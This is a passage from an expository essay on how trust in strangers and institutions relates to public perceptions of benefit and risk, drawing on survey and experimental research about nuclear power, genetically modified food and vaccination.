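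The Fukushima accident does not isolate the effect of trust on attitudes to nuclear power either. Two inquiries concluded that the accident had been preventable, and one of them found that the operator, the government and the regulators had all failed to meet basic safety requirements. Japanese people therefore had good reason to lose trust, whether or not they already disliked nuclear power. But the accident also showed that reactors are dangerous, so someone who turned against nuclear power in 2011 may have done so because they distrusted the people running it, because they feared the technology itself, or both.

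*Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures* (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013) compares national surveys in Japan from 2007 and 2011. The share of people who thought current rules were sufficient to control nuclear power fell from 19% to 9%. The share willing to accept new plants if they would help to tackle climate change fell from just over 30% to just over 20%. Trust and acceptance both fell, but in 2011 more than twice as many people would accept new plants on this condition as thought the rules were sufficient.

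Expectations of benefit fell as well. Fewer people in 2011 thought that nuclear power would contribute substantially to a secure electricity supply, but the same was true of wind, hydroelectric power and biomass, which had no part in the Fukushima accident. The researchers think people may have doubted that renewables could fill the gap quickly enough, or may have worried about electricity supply generally. The fall in the expected benefit of nuclear power is therefore not all due to distrust of the nuclear industry.

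### Accepting a technology reluctantly

Britain reacted quite differently. Public support for nuclear power did not change dramatically, although Pidgeon, Lorenzoni and Poortinga (2008), in *Climate change or nuclear power-No thanks!*, had warned that it was conditional and could do so after a major accident. One possible reason is that people who approve of a technology explain accidents in ways that preserve their approval. After Chernobyl, other researchers found that people's attitudes to nuclear power were closely related to whether they blamed that particular reactor and how its operators ran it, or nuclear technology in general. The attitude-first view predicts this relationship.

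British researchers, including Bickerstaff and Pidgeon, call conditional support for nuclear power "reluctant acceptance". People who hold this view don't like nuclear power but would put up with it to avoid something they think is worse, such as climate change or an unreliable electricity supply.

*Nuclear power, climate change and energy security* (Corner, Venables and colleagues, 2011) reports a 2010 survey of 1,822 people in Britain. The link between people's concerns and their support for nuclear power depended on the question. In general, people who were more concerned about climate change and energy security were less likely to favour nuclear power. But when a question let people express their dislike of nuclear power alongside conditional support, the same concerns went with more support. An ordinary question about support does not let a worried environmentalist say both that she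 dislikes reactors and that she would tolerate them. Corner and colleagues conclude that these concerns will increase acceptance only when people think their preferred options have run out.

This may help explain why Germans reacted to Fukushima so much more strongly than Britons. Poortinga (2014) lists several reasons from earlier work, including Germany's long history of resistance to nuclear power, intense media coverage, upcoming elections, and Germans' trust in renewable energy as an alternative. People who believe that wind and solar power can replace nuclear power have less reason to accept it reluctantly.

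However, someone who accepts nuclear power reluctantly may trust the regulator completely and still dislike the idea of leaving radioactive waste to her grandchildren. Pollsters also usually ask whether people would accept new power stations *if* they would help to tackle climate change, so someone who thinks that they wouldn't help can still say yes. Reluctant acceptance is therefore weak evidence about optimism unless pollsters also ask about perceived benefit and trust.

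### Support without more trust

The British surveys did ask about both. *Public Attitudes to Nuclear Power and Climate Change in Britain* (Poortinga, Pidgeon and colleagues, 2013) reports face-to-face surveys of people aged 15 and over from before and after Fukushima.

| Share of people in Britain who | 2005 | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| feel confident that the government regulates nuclear power adequately | 33% | 39% | 33% |
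| see benefits in nuclear power | 49% | 60% | 58% |
| see risks to Britain from nuclear power | 73% | 61% | 55% |
| would accept new power stations if they helped to tackle climate change | 54% | 56% | 47% |

In 2013, 58% of people saw benefits in nuclear power, but only 33% were confident in the government's regulation of it. At least 25% therefore saw benefits without saying they were confident in the regulation. The real share was probably higher, since some of the confident people will have seen no benefits.

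The 25% includes people who had no firm opinion of the regulation, so not all of them distrusted it. Someone can also see benefits in a power station, such as the electricity it produces, and still want it closed. When asked to weigh benefits against risks, 37% thought the benefits were greater and 29% thought the risks were.

Between 2005 and 2013, overall support for nuclear power in Britain rose from 26% to 32%, opposition fell from 37% to 29%, and perceived risk fell by 18 points. Confidence in regulation was the same at the end as at the beginning, so trust in regulation can't explain why Britons as a whole became less worried, though it may still explain why some were more worried than others in any one year.

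Acceptance for the sake of the climate, by contrast, fell from 54% to 47%. Over the same years, the share of people who thought the world's climate was changing fell from 91% to 72%, and people who doubt that it is changing have less reason to accept nuclear power as a solution. More people also answered "don't know" in 2013, which lowers most of the shares a little. Even so, acceptance seems to have depended on how much people thought they needed nuclear power as well as on what they thought of those in charge.

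Support for nuclear power has risen again in several countries in the 2020s, as governments have looked for low-carbon electricity and supplies that don't depend on imported gas. This doesn't necessarily mean that trust in the industry has grown, since people's opinions of nuclear power in Britain improved between 2005 and 2013 without such growth.

### A survey that could separate the explanations

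The nuclear evidence supports a narrow form of the carry-over view, in which people who trust the bodies in charge tend to see less risk and more benefit. It gives little support to the idea that trust in strangers has much effect beyond this. As the targeted-distrust view holds, many people see benefits in a technology whose regulation they don't trust, but the Swiss results suggest that distrust makes them less hopeful as well as more worried. The attitude-first view can explain why opinions were so stable after Fukushima. The surveys don't test the substitution view, because a reactor doesn't replace the people a distrustful person would like to avoid.

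A better survey would ask the same people how far they trust strangers, the companies that run the plants, and the regulator. For the companies and the regulator, it would ask about competence and honesty separately. It would measure perceived benefit and perceived risk on their own scales, without an "if", and then ask whether people would accept a new plant despite their doubts. It would also record how much people simply like or dislike nuclear power, and it would return to them a year or two later. The explanations would then make different predictions:

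| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Carry-over view | People with more trust at the start later see more benefit and less risk than their first answers would suggest |
| Targeted-distrust view | People who distrust the companies see much more risk but only slightly less benefit |
| Substitution view | People who distrust human operators are keener than others on plants that run automatically |
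| Attitude-first view | People who like nuclear power at the start later trust the companies and regulator more, while early trust does little to change liking |

Such a survey would need to be large to settle whether generalized trust still matters after accounting for trust in the companies and regulators. If its true standardized coefficient were 0.05, a survey would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and somewhat more because people who trust strangers also tend to trust institutions. Viklund had about 1,500 people who answered the general trust questions, spread over three countries. A coefficient that small would make little practical difference to a power company, but detecting it would show that people's view of human nature has some bearing of its own on what they expect from a reactor.

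## Genetically modified food and whether trust comes first

The attitude-first view could explain more than why Swiss opinions of nuclear power were so stable after Fukushima. If it is right, people trust those in charge of a technology because they like the technology, and many researchers have read the link between trust and optimism backwards. Genetically modified food, which comes from plants, animals or microbes whose genes scientists have altered, is a good subject for examining which comes first, because researchers have studied it with experiments as well as surveys.

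### Judging a technology by how it feels

Psychologists call the mental shortcut behind this view the affect heuristic, where "affect" means a feeling that something is good or bad. It takes a lot of knowledge to assess the benefits and risks of pesticides, but most people know at once whether they like the idea of them, and they can use this feeling as a guide. People who like the idea will tend to think pesticides are useful and safe, and people who dislike it will tend to think the opposite.

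The affect heuristic would explain why people in surveys usually think the most beneficial activities are the least risky. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, argue that in reality risk and benefit probably go together, because useful things may be safe or dangerous but societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that the inverse relationship in people's judgments was robust and linked to their overall evaluation of each activity or technology.

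Another possible explanation is that somebody rating the risk of cars also thinks about the benefits, subtracts one from the other, and gives the result as the answer, which takes calculation but no feeling. Finucane and colleagues tried to rule this out by making people hurry, since weighing pros and cons takes longer than consulting a feeling. They had 54 psychology students in Western Australia rate the risk and the benefit of 23 activities and technologies on seven-point scales. About half the students could take as long as they liked, while the others had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with a clock running down on the screen.

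| How the researchers correlated risk with benefit | No time limit | 5.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Different students' ratings of the same item, averaged over items | −0.12 | −0.37 |
| One student's ratings of different items, averaged over students | −0.33 | −0.45 |

Time pressure strengthened the negative relation, as the affect heuristic predicts. The correlation between different students' ratings went from −0.07 to −0.30 for nuclear power plants, and from 0.07 to −0.71 for alcoholic drinks. Each group had fewer than 30 students, so any one of these figures could easily be wrong by 0.3. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the relation was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. The difference in the second row of the table was of borderline statistical significance.

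In a second experiment, Finucane and colleagues gave people information designed to make them feel better or worse about a technology such as nuclear power. People's judgements of both risk and benefit changed as the researchers had predicted. This is better evidence that feelings affect these judgements, because the researchers changed the feelings directly.

Neither experiment was about trust. The attitude-first view adds that people judge a technology's managers by their feelings about the technology itself. On this view, someone who finds modified food repulsive will also think badly of the company that sells it and the regulator that approved it.

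The view is attractive mainly because a single feeling can explain why perceived benefit, perceived risk and trust are all related, whereas trust alone accounts for very little of the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. A feeling that correlated at 0.54 with perceived benefit and −0.54 with perceived risk would produce the full average correlation between the two in the Dalian meta-analysis (−0.29). If it also correlated at 0.30 with trust, it would produce the correlations of 0.16 and −0.16 that Pauer and colleagues found between trust and the two judgements. This shows only that the view is possible, because the figures come from different studies and three freely chosen numbers can match almost any three correlations with the right signs.

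The attitude-first view easily explains people who distrust strangers but are hopeful about AI, since liking AI has little to do with one's opinion of strangers. But people who distrust AI companies and are hopeful about AI should be rare on this view, because liking AI should improve their opinion of the companies. The view can allow for them only if liking is one of several influences on trust.

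### Two causal orders

The table sets out the two orders for a shopper who is thinking about a modified tomato.

| | Trust first | Attitude first |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Trust, then perceived benefit and risk, then acceptance | A general attitude, then perceived benefit, perceived risk and trust |
| Example | She trusts the food agency that approved the tomato, so she thinks it safe and useful, and buys it | She likes the idea of a tomato that keeps for weeks, so she thinks it safe and useful, and thinks the agency is doing its job |
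| If the agency became more trustworthy | She would become keener on the tomato | She would feel much the same about the tomato |

Eiser, Miles and Frewer (2002), in *Trust, perceived risk and attitudes toward food technologies*, examined trust together with risk and attitudes for food technologies in general. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, call the view that trust comes first the causal chain account, and the view that trust expresses acceptability the associationist view. They compared the two on three sets of data about the British public's views of genetically modified food and concluded that trust was an expression of how acceptable people found the food, not a cause of it. Affect also accounted for much of what perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptability had in common.

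This supports the attitude-first view, but any survey taken once can show only a limited amount about which came first. Researchers usually analyse such surveys with a structural equation model. They draw arrows between the attitudes, and a computer estimates the strength of each arrow and calculates the correlations that the arrows together would produce. The model "fits" if these are close to the correlations in the survey. Two models with different arrows can imply exactly the same correlations, so they fit equally well.

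Suppose trust correlates at 0.40 with perceived benefit, perceived benefit at 0.60 with acceptance, and trust at 0.24 with acceptance. If trust affects perceived benefit, which in turn affects acceptance, the correlation between trust and acceptance should be 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. It should also be 0.24 if acceptance affects perceived benefit, which in turn affects trust, so both models fit perfectly.

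A survey can still rule out some causal orders. In another invented case, trust correlates with acceptance at 0.40, perceived benefit with acceptance at 0.75, and trust with perceived benefit at 0.30. If trust affected acceptance only through perceived benefit, trust and acceptance would correlate at about 0.23 (0.30 × 0.75), well below the observed 0.40. If acceptance came first and affected the other two separately, trust and perceived benefit would correlate at 0.30 (0.40 × 0.75), which matches the observed value.

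The same 0.30 also follows if people's trust in the regulator leads them to accept the food, and only then do they see benefits in it. Comparing models on survey answers can therefore show that a general attitude lies between trust and more specific judgements, but not whether the attitude produced the trust or the reverse.

### Surveys that assume trust comes first

In their three American and Canadian surveys, Koralesky and colleagues assumed that trust comes first, and their model fitted the answers well each time. The evidence for a direct effect of trust on acceptance, separate from its effects through perceived benefit and risk, was weak in the first survey (P = 0.06), absent in the second (P = 0.21) and significant but modest in the third (P = 0.03). The P value is the probability of finding a link at least as strong if there were none. But we would also expect a weak direct link if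 acceptance came first and affected trust through perceived benefit and risk.

Perceived benefit has a large effect on acceptance in these surveys partly because the questions overlap. Two of the four acceptance questions asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks, so anyone who had just rated the benefits highly was likely to score highly on acceptance too.

The third survey also contains a small experiment on whether trust follows attitude. Every version described a proposal by farmers, but the researchers randomly varied what the farmers proposed. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust in the farmers was 2.5 when they wanted to protect wheat from disease and 2.3 when they wanted cattle to grow more muscle. People also thought the wheat more beneficial (2.8 against 2.6) and less risky (2.6 against 2.8). Because the proposals were assigned at random, they must have affected trust, unless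 the difference was due to chance (P = 0.04 for all the proposals together). The attitude-first view predicts this difference, but the difference is small, and people may think farmers know more about wheat than about the genes of cattle.

The Chinese survey reported in *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance* also assumed that trust comes first. Students interviewed 1,091 adults face to face in 2019, and the researchers distinguished three kinds of trust. These are the standardized coefficients:

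| Trust in | Perceived benefit | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public organisations, such as the national food regulator | 0.317 | −0.014 (not significant) |
| Industrial organisations, such as food companies | 0.049 (not significant) | −0.072 |
| The science behind modified food | 0.067 (p = .069) | −0.364 |

According to the model, people one standard deviation higher in trust in public organisations would be about 0.17 standard deviations higher in acceptance of modified food because they see more benefit in it and, as a result, less risk. But the three kinds of trust together accounted for only about 7% of the variation in perceived benefit. People's hopes for modified food must therefore depend mostly on other things, possibly including a general liking for it.

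The strong link between trust in the science and perceived risk is less impressive than it looks. Interviewers measured this trust by asking whether the food could have harmful side effects that scientists don't yet know about, and answering yes is almost the same as saying the food is risky.

The researchers also assumed that seeing more benefit makes people see less risk (−0.390), because it is uncomfortable to think something both very good and very dangerous. The data would fit just as well if a general liking raised perceived benefit and lowered perceived risk. In their model, risk mattered more than benefit for acceptance (−0.455 against 0.345), the reverse of the North American result. This is possibly because the Chinese questions were about buying the food, and people may be more cautious about what they eat than about what they approve of. The researchers note that they surveyed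 people only once, and recommend following them over time.

### An experiment with beer and yoghurt

*Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl, 2003) reports an experiment on 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom that tested whether trust comes first. *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe* (Scholderer, 2004) describes the method in detail and reanalyses the data.

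Interviewers approached shoppers in large malls in the summer of 1999. They first asked whether using gene technology in food production was good or bad, whether it was wise or foolish, and whether the shopper was for or against it. Each shopper then looked at four beers or four yoghurts, one of which was labelled as genetically modified. The modified beer was cheap and took less energy to brew, and the modified yoghurt was fat-free and smooth without additives.

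Most of the shoppers also received something to read, either a four-page brochure with the arguments on both sides or a one-page leaflet about the modified product. The named source, chosen at random, was a European industry association, a European consumer association or the European Commission. The researchers had invented the two associations and told everyone so at the end. About 200 shoppers received nothing to read. All the shoppers then rated the benefits and risks of modified food, and those who had read something also rated the expertise and trustworthiness of its source.

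The leaflet hardly changed shoppers' attitudes, and it made very little difference which organisation it came from. If trust came first, the leaflet should have been more persuasive from a trusted organisation than from a distrusted one. Shoppers' existing attitudes did predict how much they trusted the source. Frewer and colleagues concluded that attitudes to modified food were driving trust.

Scholderer compared how much of the variation in ratings of the source was due to shoppers' earlier attitudes and how much to the organisation named.

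| Rating of the source | Due to earlier attitude | Due to the organisation | Range across the four countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 7% | 4% | 3–8% for attitude, 2–5% for organisation |
| Trustworthiness | 10% | 6% | 3–8% for attitude, 2–5% for organisation |

Scholderer says that people's earlier attitudes had almost twice as large an effect as the organisation speaking. But the overall figures for trustworthiness can't be simple averages, because they are higher than the figure for any single country. Averaging the four countries gives about 6% for attitude and 4% for the organisation. In Germany and Italy, the organisation affected trustworthiness at least as much as attitude did. It seems safer to say that earlier attitudes mattered somewhat more than the organisation, and that neither mattered very much.

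The experiment's design favoured the attitude-first view. The researchers had invented the association, so it had no record and shoppers had little to judge it by except its name, its message and their own opinions. They might have relied more on past performance when judging a regulator they had known for years.

Frewer and colleagues also had little chance of finding an effect of trust on attitudes, because the leaflets changed almost nobody's mind, which left little room for trust in their source to make a difference. A few minutes' reading in a shopping mall may be too little to change an opinion, whoever wrote the text. The researchers measured attitudes before trust, but they could not randomly assign attitudes. A shopper who disliked modified food in 1999 may have done so because she had distrusted the food industry for a decade.

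Interviewers excluded shoppers who gave the technology the worst possible rating on all three opening questions. These shoppers may well have been the most likely to dismiss a source that praised it, so the experiment could understate the effect of attitude on trust.

Even taken at face value, the results suggest that many people could be optimistic about the technology while having relatively little trust in the source. An effect of 7% means a correlation of about 0.26. By the formula used earlier for trust and optimism, about 41% of the people who liked the technology more than the typical shopper did would still have rated the source's expertise below the typical rating.

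Some evidence also suggests that trust depends on events as well as on liking. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, recount Paul Slovic's 1993 finding that negative events in nuclear energy affected people's reported trust much more than positive ones. On the attitude-first view, a leak at a power station could lower trust by making people like nuclear power less. But if news that an inspector had taken bribes lowered trust without changing opinions of the technology, trust would have to be more than an expression of liking.

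### People who see both benefit and risk

*GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) grouped respondents to a 1999 round of the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, by whether they thought modified food would benefit many people and whether they thought it posed a risk to future generations. The paper counted the people who thought both, who would be rare if people judged a technology only by whether they liked it.

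| Group | Sees benefit | Sees risk | Share of respondents | Share of the group that would encourage modified food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | Yes | Yes | 18% | 52% |
| Relaxed | Yes | No | 14% | 81% |
| Sceptical | No | Yes | 62% | 17% |
| Uninterested | No | No | 6% | 27% |

In all, 32% saw benefits and 80% saw risks. If the two judgements were unrelated, about 26% of people would have seen both (0.32 × 0.80), but only 18% did. The correlation implied by the table is about −0.41, so people who saw benefits were less likely to see risks, as the affect heuristic predicts. Still, more than half of those who saw benefits also saw risks. These figures cover only the 4,524 people, out of about 17,000 surveyed, who had a definite opinion on both questions. People with strong feelings are probably overrepresented among them, which would make the affect heuristic look more accurate here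 than it would among Europeans in general.

People who saw both benefit and risk in modified food were nearly twice as likely to favour encouraging it as people who saw neither. If support depended only on benefit minus risk, we would expect the two groups to be about equally keen. Gaskell and colleagues argue that a new product has to offer some improvement before people will consider it. In the group discussions they held in ten countries, people asked why anyone should modify food when the shops were already full.

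On this account, risk matters mainly to people who already see a benefit. Among people who saw a benefit, support was 81% for those who saw no risk and 52% for those who saw one. Among people who saw no benefit, the figures were 27% and 17%. The difference between these two gaps was statistically significant, but including it in a regression raised the share of the variation in support explained only from 27.0% to 27.3%.

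Gaskell and colleagues measured trust by asking whether government, industry and shops were each doing a good or a bad job for society on biotechnology. Each additional point on this four-point scale was associated with 51% higher odds of seeing no risk among people who saw benefits, and with 22% lower odds of seeing no benefit among people who saw risks. Trust was therefore related to both judgements, and somewhat more closely to risk, as the targeted-distrust view predicts. Moving from the bottom to the top of the scale would multiply the odds of seeing no risk by about 3.4 (1.51³) and roughly halve the odds of seeing no benefit (0.78³).

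Optimism about technology in general showed a different pattern. The researchers counted how many of six other technologies, including the internet and space exploration, respondents expected to improve life over the next 20 years. Each additional technology went with 18% lower odds of being in the sceptical group rather than the trade-off group. But among people who saw benefits in modified food, more optimistic respondents were no more likely to think it free of risk (odds ratio 1.01).

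This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the attitude-first view, in which one good feeling both raises perceived benefit and lowers perceived risk. Liking technology in general seems to have raised people's hopes without calming their fears. A defender of this view could say that the feeling that matters is about modified food in particular, which Gaskell and colleagues did not measure separately.

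### Following the same people over time

Repeated surveys of the same people can separate differences between people from changes within a person, which a single survey can't do. Suppose Anna's trust in politicians averages 6 out of 10 over several years and Marek's averages 4. If Anna is more hopeful about AI than Marek, the difference may come from anything else in which they differ, such as education or temperament. If Anna's trust falls from 7 to 5 after a scandal and she becomes less hopeful about AI at the same time, her upbringing can't explain the change, because it has stayed the same.

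Researchers can estimate both in one equation:

attitude = constant + B × (a person's average trust) + W × (trust now − that person's average trust) + everything else

B is the effect between people, and W is the effect within a person. A survey taken only once can't estimate W because each person gives a single answer.

Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026), in *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, used a model of this kind to analyse a survey that questioned 8,806 people in six European countries three times. People whose political trust was higher on average had more positive and fewer negative attitudes to AI, and the link was strong, especially for trust in the European Union. These are differences between people. Their abstract, presented at a conference in May 2026, doesn't report effects within a person, so it doesn't show whether people become more hopeful about AI when their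 trust rises.

The finding is still useful because it concerns trust in political institutions, which are not closely tied to AI. Food regulators approve modified food, so people's views of the food can easily affect their views of the regulator. It is harder to see how liking chatbots would make somebody trust a parliament. The idea that attitudes to a technology shape trust is therefore less plausible here than for modified food, although the European Union does regulate AI, and people who dislike its rules may trust it less. A generally hopeful outlook might also make people think well of both politics and AI.

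An estimate of W would help to rule out a stable outlook of that kind. If people with more trust are more hopeful, but their hopes don't change when their trust does, then trust is probably not what makes them hopeful. If hopes and trust do change together, either could have changed first, or one piece of news could have changed both. Three interviews provide only two intervals in which to see which changed first, and if most people's attitudes barely change between interviews, even 8,806 respondents may include too few changes to show the order.

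## Vaccines and the difference between personal and national trust

People who tell a survey that they approve of nuclear power or genetically modified food rarely have to act on that opinion. Most people do eventually face a choice about vaccination, and health authorities count how many are vaccinated. A vaccine's benefit also depends partly on how many other people have it. In the nuclear surveys, trust in strangers seemed to explain little beyond what trust in institutions explained, but it could matter more for vaccines.

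### Why strangers might matter more

A vaccine that stops people from passing on a disease also protects the people around them. Suppose each infected person would infect R others if nobody were immune. If a share *v* of the population is immune, each infected person infects only R × (1 − *v*) others. The epidemic shrinks when this number falls below 1, which happens when

*v* > 1 − 1/R

If R is 3, for example, two thirds of the population must be immune. Beyond that point, even unvaccinated people are fairly safe, an effect epidemiologists call herd immunity.

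Herd immunity gives people a reason to leave vaccination to others. A healthy 25-year-old is in little danger from flu, and in even less if everyone around him is immune, but he alone has to put up with the side effects of his shot. If many people reason like this, too few get vaccinated. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, and use the term "free riders" for people who enjoy the protection without contributing to it.

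Eisnecker, Kroh and Kühne (2022), in *The role of generalized trust in COVID-19 vaccine acceptance*, argue that generalized trust may help to solve the free-rider problem. People who trust strangers expect them to get vaccinated too, so they think the vaccination effort will succeed and don't worry about being taken advantage of. People who expect others to free-ride may not want to be among the few who get vaccinated.

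But trust could also have the opposite effect. Suppose the 25-year-old's risk of serious illness is 2 in 1,000 if few other people get vaccinated and 1 in 1,000 if most do. If he trusts others to get vaccinated, he will expect his own injection to reduce his risk by half as much. Trust will make him keener to get vaccinated only if he also wants to protect other people or do his share.

In his dissertation, *Generalized trust and the collective action dilemma of immunization*, the Swedish political scientist Björn Rönnerstrand used an experiment with hypothetical scenarios and found that altruism was an important link between generalized trust and willingness to get vaccinated. Trusting people seemed willing to protect others even if others did nothing in return. However, the experiment could vary the scenarios but not how trusting the participants were, so trusting people may be more generous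 for some reason other than their trust.

### The 2009 flu vaccine

When a new strain of influenza, A(H1N1) or swine flu, spread around the world in 2009, Sweden vaccinated about 60% of its population. *Social capital and immunisation against the 2009 A(H1N1) pandemic in Sweden*, also by Rönnerstrand, uses a postal survey of a random sample of Swedes aged 16 to 85, of whom 59% took part. Among the 2,130 people in the analysis, those with high generalized trust had significantly higher odds of intending to get vaccinated than those with low trust, after controlling for trust in health care, age, sex, education, health and worry about the pandemic. People with medium trust in health care also had higher odds than those with low trust in it.

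The study measured people's intentions rather than their behavior. Distrustful people may also have been less likely to return the questionnaire, so the survey may have missed some of the people most relevant to the question.

Rönnerstrand's *Social capital and immunization against the 2009 A(H1N1) pandemic* (2014) compares actual vaccination rates in American states with three estimates of each state's social capital, meaning the trust and cooperation in a community. The correlation was strong, and an association remained when he controlled for each state's health spending per person, population, population density and median age. But a well-run state government may both encourage trust and get vaccines to clinics quickly, and none of these controls measures how well a state is run.

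In the dissertation, people in high-trust states were also more likely to accept the vaccine than people with similar characteristics in low-trust states. Trust in one's community therefore seems to matter for individuals, although this comparison has the same weakness as the one between states.

### Trust in people and trust in institutions together

Researchers have studied generalized trust much less than trust in government. *Trust, trust repair, and public health* reviews 154 reports on trust and health behaviour, of which 110 covered trust in government and only eight related generalized trust to vaccination. Three surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic help fill the gap.

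Eisnecker and colleagues analysed telephone interviews with 5,341 people in Germany in January and February 2021, when the first vaccines had just become available. Respondents rated the statements "People can generally be trusted" and "You can't rely on anyone nowadays", and the researchers averaged the answers into a trust score from 1 to 4. Among people with very high trust, 75% wanted the vaccine as soon as it was offered to them, compared with 42% of those with low trust.

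Most of this 33-point gap disappeared when the researchers controlled for age, education, income, politics and satisfaction with the government's handling of the pandemic. Each step on the trust scale was then associated with a 5-point higher chance of accepting the vaccine. The two groups were about two steps apart, so about 10 points of the gap remained. Satisfaction with the government was a stronger predictor. People one standard deviation higher in satisfaction were about 12 points more likely to accept the vaccine, compared with about 3 points for the same increase in generalized trust.

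If the free-rider argument is right, trust in others should matter most for people in little danger, because people in greater danger have a selfish reason to get vaccinated. Among those whom the German authorities classed as low-risk, each step up in trust was associated with a 9-point higher chance of accepting vaccination, compared with about 4 points among the others. This difference was marginally significant (p < 0.10). It did not appear when the researchers used people's own estimates of their risk, but those estimates were poor. On average, people put their chance of a life-threatening infection within a year at 23%.

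Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite (2022), in *Trust and vaccination intentions*, analysed 973 responses to an online survey of Lithuanians in January 2021. The survey measured six kinds of trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust in "people you do not know personally" correlated at only 0.07 with the intention to get vaccinated, while trust in the government, science, drug companies, the healthcare system and the media correlated at between 0.36 and 0.43. In a model with all six kinds of trust, each extra point of trust in drug companies raised the probability of strongly agreeing to vaccination by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for science and 3.7 for the government. Each extra point of trust in strangers lowered it by 1.7 points, which suggests that some trusting people may have left vaccination to others, though Galdikiene and colleagues advise caution about so small an effect.

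Jennings, Valgarðsson and colleagues (2023), in *Trust and vaccine hesitancy during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 9,421 people in France, Germany, Spain, Croatia, Argentina, Brazil and India in late 2021. They counted people as willing to be vaccinated if they had had a dose or would accept one. Trust in other people had no significant link with willingness. Trust in health institutions had by far the strongest link of any kind of trust. With trust in political institutions and the media held fixed, the odds of being willing were about 15 times as high among people who trusted health institutions most as among those who trusted them least. If half of the least trusting people were willing, for example, about 94% of the most trusting would be.

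| Source | Outcome | Other trust held fixed | Result for generalized trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Social capital and immunisation against the 2009 A(H1N1) pandemic in Sweden* | Intention | Trust in health care | Higher odds for people with high trust |
| Eisnecker and colleagues | Already vaccinated, or wanting it as soon as offered | Satisfaction with the government | 5 points more likely per step on a scale from 1 to 4 |
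| Galdikiene and colleagues | Strong intention | Trust in five kinds of institution | 1.7 points less likely per step on a scale from 1 to 7 |
| Jennings and colleagues | Vaccinated or willing | Trust, mistrust and distrust of the government | Slightly negative (p = 0.08) |

The studies with positive results controlled for fewer kinds of institutional trust. This can't fully explain the difference, because trust in people had little or no link with willingness to get vaccinated in Lithuania and the seven countries even before the researchers added controls. The questions may also matter, since half of the German scale is the statement that you can't rely on anyone nowadays, and people who agree with that may be disappointed in the government and doctors as well as in strangers.

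The estimate of 15 for health institutions may overstate the effect of trust. By late 2021 health services had been urging people to get vaccinated for months, and some people who disliked the vaccine may have lost trust in the health service for that reason, as the attitude-first view predicts.

### Living in a country that trusts science

Both a person's own trust and other people's trust can affect her. *Trust in science, social consensus, and vaccine confidence* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and Jackson, 2021) analysed the 2018 Wellcome Global Monitor, which asked over 120,000 people in 126 countries about their trust in science and scientists, and whether they thought vaccines were safe, effective and important for children. Measured this way, confidence in vaccines combines high perceived benefit with low perceived risk.

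Sturgis and colleagues found that people were more likely to be confident about vaccines in countries with more trust in science on average, even compared with people elsewhere who trusted science just as much. The idea can be written as an equation:

confidence = *a* + *b* × (own trust) + *c* × (country's average trust)

Here *b* is the difference that a person's own trust makes, and *c* is the extra difference that living in a trusting country makes. Averaging the equation over everyone in a country gives

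average confidence = *a* + (*b* + *c*) × (country's average trust)

If *b* were 5 and *c* were 8 (invented numbers), two neighbours who differed by one point in trust would differ by 5 points in confidence, but two countries whose average trust differed by one point would differ by 13 (5 + 8) points in average confidence. Using the 13 to predict how neighbours differ would be an ecological fallacy, as would treating the 38-country result for AI as a fact about individuals.

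Sturgis and colleagues also examined how much people in each country agreed about whether science is trustworthy, which they call social consensus. Two countries can have the same average trust but different levels of consensus. On a scale from 1 to 4, almost everyone in one country might answer 3, while in another half the people answer 2 and half answer 4. In countries with more consensus that science is trustworthy, both a person's own trust in science and the country's average trust were more strongly linked to confidence in vaccines.

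Living in a trusting country could plausibly affect whether a mother with doubts about science vaccinates her child. If her doctor, her sister and the child's nursery all treat vaccination as normal, she may go along with them. In a divided country, she can more easily find friends and news that confirm her doubts.

It is less obvious why consensus should strengthen the effect of a person's own trust. People who trust science in a divided country may hear more argument about what the science is, so their trust may predict their view of vaccines less well. The survey can't confirm either explanation, because it observed people only once and because countries that agree about science may also have better health services.

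Trust in government was also more strongly related to willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine across countries than among individuals. Jennings and colleagues used the next Wellcome Global Monitor, from late 2020 and early 2021, which asked people whether they would agree to be vaccinated at no cost. After adjusting for personal characteristics and national development, about 54% of people who did not trust their government at all would agree, compared with about 71% of those who trusted it a lot. If only a person's own trust mattered, differences in trust could explain a gap of at most 17 points between countries. But the trend across countries rose from under 50% willing where about a fifth of people trusted the government to nearly 80% where almost everyone did.

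The additional difference could come from living among people who trust the government, or from other differences between countries. In some countries, for instance, people may not feel free to tell an interviewer that they distrust the government or would refuse its vaccine.

Personal and national results differ most on generalized trust. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022) compares the share of people who had received at least one vaccine dose by the end of September 2021 across upper-middle-income and high-income countries. Coverage was clearly higher in countries where more people say that most people can be trusted (p < 0.0001), although trust in people hardly mattered among individuals in the surveys from Lithuania and the seven countries. Countries with less corruption also had higher coverage. Low trust in people is highly correlated with corruption and income inequality,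 and the analysis examined these factors one at a time, so it can't show which of them mattered. The researchers stress that their analysis is ecological and was not designed to identify causes.

### Vaccinated but distrustful, and the reverse

More than half of the people in the Wellcome survey who did not trust their government at all would still have agreed to be vaccinated. In Lithuania, 69% of respondents intended to get vaccinated, but only about 48% trusted drug companies and 47% the government. So at least a fifth of respondents intended to get vaccinated without saying they trusted drug companies, and at least a fifth without saying they trusted the government. Only 23% trusted strangers, so at least 46% of respondents intended to get vaccinated without trusting them. These groups include people who were neutral rather than distrustful.

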